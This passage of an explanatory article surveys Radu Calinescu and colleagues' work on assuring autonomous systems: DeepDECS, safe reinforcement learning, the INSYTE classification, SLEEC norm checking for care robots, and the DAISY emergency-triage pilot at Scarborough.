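Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding a check cannot make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. The proof assumes that the error rates are known exactly. In practice, each new check splits the test cases into twice as many groups, with fewer cases in each. DeepDECS uses a single estimate for every rate, whereas FACT would give a range.

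### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on the error rates staying the same in use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that has to work in snow.

A controller that exceeds its requirement by a wider margin can tolerate more change. If nothing else changed, the cautious robot in the calculation above would meet the 0.9 requirement until the network confidently missed about 30% of collision courses, up from 3%. The fastest controller that just met the requirement would have almost no margin. The case studies could not test the assumption because their test data came from the same simulator, or the same study of drivers, as the training data.

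Calinescu and colleagues suggest monitoring the system and repeating the synthesis with new data when conditions change. A rise in failed checks could be one warning sign. It would reveal that a network had become less confident in snow, for example, but not that it was making more mistakes while remaining confident.

Gricel Vázquez and Calum Imrie, who worked on DeepDECS, have since studied this problem with Gerasimou and others, though without Calinescu. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that updates a Markov chain of the situations a simulated ship meets. When the model predicts that a requirement will be violated, the software finds the most dangerous situations and stops the ship from continuing through them, for example with an emergency stop. This restored compliance in 14 of 20 simulated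 disturbances, while a fixed controller failed in all 20. The experiment shows that the adaptation works as designed, but it doesn't show that the ship would be safe, because the requirements were very weak. One allowed up to a 95% chance of a near-collision over the next 50 situations.

### Learning without accidents

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its behaviour changes as it learns, so error rates measured beforehand soon go out of date. Some of the trials may also be dangerous.

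The TASP team's first approach was to verify safety requirements before the agent starts learning. A 2017 method, which the University of York describes on its older TASP page, uses probabilistic model checking to find parts of a model where every solution meets the requirements, and lets the agent explore only those parts. This guarantees that the agent's solution meets the requirements, but someone has to supply the model.

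Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, including Calinescu, developed a method called ADVICE that needs no prior knowledge. They described it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024) and presented the work at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. ADVICE adds a shield that intervenes if the agent's proposed action and current situation together resemble combinations that have proved unsafe. It judges this with a contrastive autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs so that similar cases lie close together and different ones far apart. The shield learns what is unsafe during training, so it needs some experience of unsafe actions before it can recognise them. It therefore suits a simulator, or a robot whose early mistakes do little damage, better than a setting where the first accident could kill someone.

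Too much caution can also be a problem. Many safe-learning methods use a safety critic, a network that estimates how much harm an action will eventually lead to. If the critic overestimates harm everywhere, all actions look about equally bad, and the agent can't learn which changes would make its behaviour safer. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) limit the overestimation mainly to harmful situations in which the critic is uncertain, so that its estimates elsewhere still differ enough between actions for the agent to learn from them.

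In Bethell and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced safety violations by about 40% and earned rewards at least as high as those of other methods. They also report that the error in the critic's gradients, which give the direction in which the agent should change, fell by about 83%. This supports their explanation of why the method works. The agent still commits violations, though, and unlike the 2017 method, this one gives no guarantee in advance. A safety case could use such results as test evidence, alongside some other protection against the remaining violations.

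### Classifying agentic AI

The systems described so far each have a fairly narrow job. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range, from traditional rule-based software to agentic AI. Porter and colleagues use "agentic AI" to mean autonomous systems that pursue broad, multi-layered goals using foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots). They argue that AI has outgrown the older classification schemes.

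INSYTE describes a system by its position on eight scales: underspecification, adaptiveness, breadth of functionality, depth of functionality, diversity of the environment, dynamism of the environment, independence from human intervention, and independence from human oversight. A diagram with eight spokes shows these positions. The same scales apply to old and new systems, so people can compare an AI agent with more familiar technology. The University of York offers a free online tool for drawing the diagrams and intends them to help engineers, users and others discuss a system and plan its assurance.

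A stop-sign detector, for example, would score high on underspecification, since nobody can fully define what it should recognise, but low on breadth. An AI agent that carries out varied office work would probably score high on both. If it worked for hours without anyone watching or stepping in, it would also score high on the two kinds of independence. The diagram would help a safety engineer see where the agent differs from the detector, but not establish whether the agent is safe enough to use. The engineer couldn't simply apply AMLAS next, because its data and training stages are designed for a component that developers train for a defined task.

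## Social and legal rules for autonomous systems, and a hospital trial

A care robot could stay within every limit on collisions and still behave unacceptably, for example by filming someone who is undressed. Calinescu worked on such problems as leader of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience, a £3 million project that UK Research and Innovation funded from November 2020. The project brought together computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists from York, Sheffield, Lancaster, Southampton and the Open University.

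Calinescu said in the University of York's *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020) that several limitations "prevent us from safely introducing" autonomous systems. A major limitation was that these systems could not yet both adapt to unexpected situations and respect people's norms. The University of Southampton's *REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts (REASON)*, which describes the project under its other name, adds that such systems will have to provide evidence that they comply.

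### From a principle to a rule

UNESCO, the OECD and others have published principles for AI, such as respect for privacy and human autonomy, but programmers can't implement these directly. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process for turning principles into SLEEC requirements and checking a system against them. Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these tasks.

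The developers first list what the robot can detect and do. For example, a camera lets it notice a fall but also raises privacy questions. Then a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators and users chooses the relevant principles and a practical stand-in for each. For autonomy, the stand-in is whether the person agrees to a call for help.

Next, the group writes rules in a small formal language that resembles English. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a deadline, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". In plain words, the first version of the rule about falls is:

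- When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

### Checking the rules

Software translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact over time. A model checker called FDR then looks for conflicts and redundancies. FDR determines only whether a sequence of events is possible, unlike the probabilistic model checkers in Calinescu's other work, which calculate how likely an event is.

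Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) illustrate redundancy in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* with two rules for a firefighting drone. The first requires the drone to sound an alarm if its camera starts recording near a person, and the second requires it to do so within two seconds. Any drone that obeys the second rule also obeys the first, so the developers can drop the first.

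The care robot's rules contain a conflict. Suppose the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot must not call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds half a minute after the fall, the robot must call by 12:02:30, and it can't obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot at least a minute to call whenever an alarm follows a fall. (Their text gives the original ban as three minutes and their table as four, but the conflict arises either way.)

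Comparing rules in pairs misses some faults. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that examines all the rules together. The group lists harms that the rules must prevent and useful actions that they must still allow, and a program checks the rules against both lists. Calinescu and colleagues apply this method to the care robot and find a more serious problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the call when the person may need it most.

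Under the revised rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must therefore also be able to check whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether they respond.

The raw output of these programs means little to most lawyers or ethicists. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a large language model to explain each inconsistency in ordinary language. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes another tool for people without technical training. Its developers had used its components in nine case studies, but they tried the improved version with only four people.

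### Checking the robot's design

The last stage compares the consistent rules with a model of the robot's software to check whether the robot would break them. Engineers draw the model as a diagram, and a tool translates it into the same notation as the rules.

In the care-robot example, the engineers mistakenly give priority to finishing the current task. The model checker finds a sequence in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and calls for help after five, although the person agrees to the call and the limit for making it is four minutes. Once the engineers correct the design, existing tools can generate code from it.

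Calinescu and colleagues also propose "guardrails", which are separate checks that block forbidden actions while the robot runs. They describe the guardrail for the revised rule as stopping the robot from calling unless the person assents or there is another emergency, such as a fire. This again leaves out the case where the person is unconscious. The wording is probably just loose, but a programmer who followed it would bring back the fault that the earlier check had removed, so the guardrails also need checking against the rules.

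Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the method to the firefighting drone and to a robot that helps people dress, using rules that lawyers and ethicists had helped to identify. This showed that the method can handle models of two quite different machines. In the rule language, the robot can always find out immediately, for example, whether a person is nearby or how distressed the user is. A real robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, and it will sometimes be wrong. DeepDECS includes such errors in its calculations, but a SLEEC check treats the answer as correct.

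### Whether they are the right rules

A set of rules can pass every consistency check and still be bad. One rule requires the drone to go home instead of sounding its alarm if a person is nearby when its camera starts. The rule doesn't apply when the air temperature is above 35 °C, because Getir Yaman and colleagues treat such heat as a sign of fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. In a heatwave, the drone could therefore film bystanders when nothing was burning. FDR would not find this fault, because the rule doesn't contradict anything. Feng and colleagues' method could find it, but only if someone had listed it as a harm.

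The care robot's revised rule is also open to question, because shortening the ban to one minute weakens the protection for everyone who refuses help after a fall, even when there is no fire. A separate exception for smoke would also have removed the conflict, while keeping the four-minute ban for other falls. Both solutions are consistent, so the choice between them depends on how much weight people give to a refusal.

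Calinescu and colleagues leave such choices to the group that writes the rules. When the software finds a conflict, the group discusses it and revises the rules, often by adding an exception that gives one value priority over another. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. If the user is also highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway. These exceptions put privacy above obedience, and relief from distress above privacy.

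The same paper criticises earlier formal versions of such rules, including one that Calinescu helped develop, for treating "unless" as a logical "or". This can produce inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. The language that Getir Yaman and colleagues use avoids the problem by giving priority to the last exception that applies.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) states human values as goals alongside the system's practical goals, so that people can start negotiating conflicts earlier, before they settle the detailed rules. The researchers tried this on a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

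Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions may not end in agreement. They say researchers still need to develop methods for negotiating priorities and for deciding when a set of rules is good enough. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Calinescu and colleagues think the developers should cancel the project if the group can't agree, or if the robot would need an ability that is too expensive or doesn't exist. They consider cancellation a good outcome in these cases.

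That is a reasonable answer when people disagree openly, but it doesn't help much if everyone present accepts a rule that turns out badly for someone who wasn't there. A company that has already spent money on a product may also be less willing to cancel it.

Calinescu has also worked on autonomous systems outside care, including with N. Dandy on Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection (ASPEN), a 2023–24 project that Feng and colleagues cite.

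### DAISY

The team's best-known attempt to bring an autonomous system into a hospital is DAISY, the Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage. Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs treatment. Calinescu led the university project with Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, a consultant in emergency medicine at York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals.

A patient who agrees to use DAISY goes to a separate bay. The software asks for the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and the part of the body affected. It then explains how to measure temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen with the devices provided. An algorithm called dAvInci compares this information with rules written by an emergency clinician, and DAISY prints a report of possible conditions, suggested tests, simple treatments such as painkillers, and referrals. A clinician can accept, change or reject any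 part of the report.

According to the University of York's *DAISY*, the team chose written rules over a trained model so that clinicians could see the reasons for each suggestion. Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues, in *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, give the rule for possible meningitis as an example. The patient must have

- symptoms in the head or neck;
- a rash, or sensitivity to light, or a headache together with vomiting;
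- at least two of the following: a temperature below 36 °C or above 37.9 °C, a pulse above 90, and more than 20 breaths a minute.

A patient with a headache, vomiting, a temperature of 38.5 °C and a pulse of 95 matches the rule. If the same patient had a pulse of 88 and normal breathing, the rule would not match and DAISY would not suggest meningitis. A doctor can see exactly why the rule did not match and may still suspect meningitis.

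In an early test, the team ran 6,237 invented patients through DAISY, and its medical expert judged 81.74% of the results correct. The paper describes this as a percentage of reports, but it is probably a percentage of the individual assessments in them, because it was calculated from a total of 20,790, more than three for each patient, of which 16,995 were correct. The team attributed the errors mainly to missing rules and to different names for the same or similar illnesses.

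The result is only a rough guide to how DAISY would perform in a hospital. Clinicians on the team supplied the rules and the invented patients, and also did the marking. All the patients had a blood oxygen level above 95%, so the test did not show how DAISY handles low oxygen, one of the more important warning signs in an emergency department.

Twelve people with a background in computer science also tried the prototype. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4 for ease of use but only 3 for reliability. The medical devices averaged 3.33 for ease of use, and the statement that the user would probably need technical help with them averaged 3.42.

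Using a mock triage room at York, the team found other practical problems. The University of York's *Outcomes* reports that hair can spoil a forehead temperature reading and that people often use blood pressure monitors incorrectly. Hospital records were also hard to use for training and testing, because they often give the final diagnosis, made after further tests, instead of the triage assessment.

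### What clinicians thought

In July and August 2022, researchers interviewed nine NHS practitioners with emergency experience for 45 minutes to an hour each. *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023) reports that most favoured DAISY, provided it had safeguards. They expected it to shorten waits, take a basic history and pick out very sick patients sooner. Some thought patients might find it easier to tell a machine about domestic abuse or an embarrassing injury.

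The researchers also used a language model to label the emotion in each passage of the interviews. They scored positive passages as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. The average was 0.55 for passages about DAISY and 0.24 for the interviews as a whole. Two people's averages for DAISY were zero, and everyone else's were positive. This is weak evidence in DAISY's favour, because the practitioners were comparing an overcrowded service they knew with a system they had to imagine.

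Their objections were more specific. Several said they rely on a patient's appearance, body language and smell. One described worrying about a patient "even though all the numbers are fine". DAISY could miss such a patient, since it relies on measurements and what patients report. Others worried that a doctor who had read DAISY's suggestion might look only for signs that confirmed it, or that older patients and people with hearing difficulties would struggle to use DAISY. One said they would not use it and that it "would not be workable".

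All nine wanted to know that DAISY was safe and accurate before using it. A doctoral project at York has since set out to let the system use observations such as a cough or the patient's complexion.

### The Scarborough pilot

York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025) announced a six-month pilot on 17 March 2025. The official record, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), is in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, and dates the first enrolment to 21 February 2025. In June 2025, ISRCTN still listed a target of 100 patients and an end date of 31 August. The study enrolled 156 patients and finished on 31 March 2026.

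The record, last edited on 8 April 2026, contains no results. The team had intended to publish by 30 June 2026.

Adults who came to the emergency department could volunteer unless they were too unwell. Volunteers spent up to half an hour with DAISY in a private cubicle, then answered five questions about how satisfied they were. They kept their place in the normal queue, and clinicians based treatment on their own diagnosis, not DAISY's.

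This protected the patients, but it means the pilot can't show whether DAISY shortens waits. The pilot's main purpose was to find out whether patients accept the system, and the main registered outcome is whether DAISY produces a report. The team also planned to compare the reports with clinicians' opinions, which would give more information about safety. ISRCTN lists that comparison among the study's aims but not among its main or key secondary outcomes.

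The humanoid robot was less independent than it might look. Under the operating instructions in Waine (2025), *Feasibility study to demonstrate patient acceptability and system performance of DAISY*, a researcher in the room clicks commands on a laptop to make the robot welcome the patient, offer help and say thank you. The patient enters the information on a tablet. The pilot therefore tested the questionnaire and the measurements more than the robot's ability to look after patients by itself, and required a member of staff for every patient.

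Calinescu had different roles in the university project and the hospital study, so sources give him different titles. The University of York's *Research team* page and its February 2024 news release list him as principal investigator and co-lead of the university project. Ashaolu was the principal investigator of the hospital study in Scarborough, and the hospital's March 2025 announcement calls Calinescu a co-investigator.

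### Public statements

Calinescu has been cautious in public about AI in healthcare. In the University of York's *Could AI and robotics reduce emergency room waiting time?* (2024), he said many health systems already use robots and AI, but mostly for deliveries, maintenance and the diagnosis of particular conditions. He thought researchers needed to better understand how the technology could support medics, including by interacting with patients, and how its users would perceive it. He said much the same when the Scarborough pilot was announced.

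In their 2026 paper on SLEEC requirements, Calinescu and his co-authors also call for changes in professional education. They say people without technical training often propose rules that no engineer could implement, while engineers overlook subtleties in the rules they receive. They want universities and professional societies to teach engineers about social and legal norms, and to teach lawyers, regulators and other specialists what AI can and can't do.
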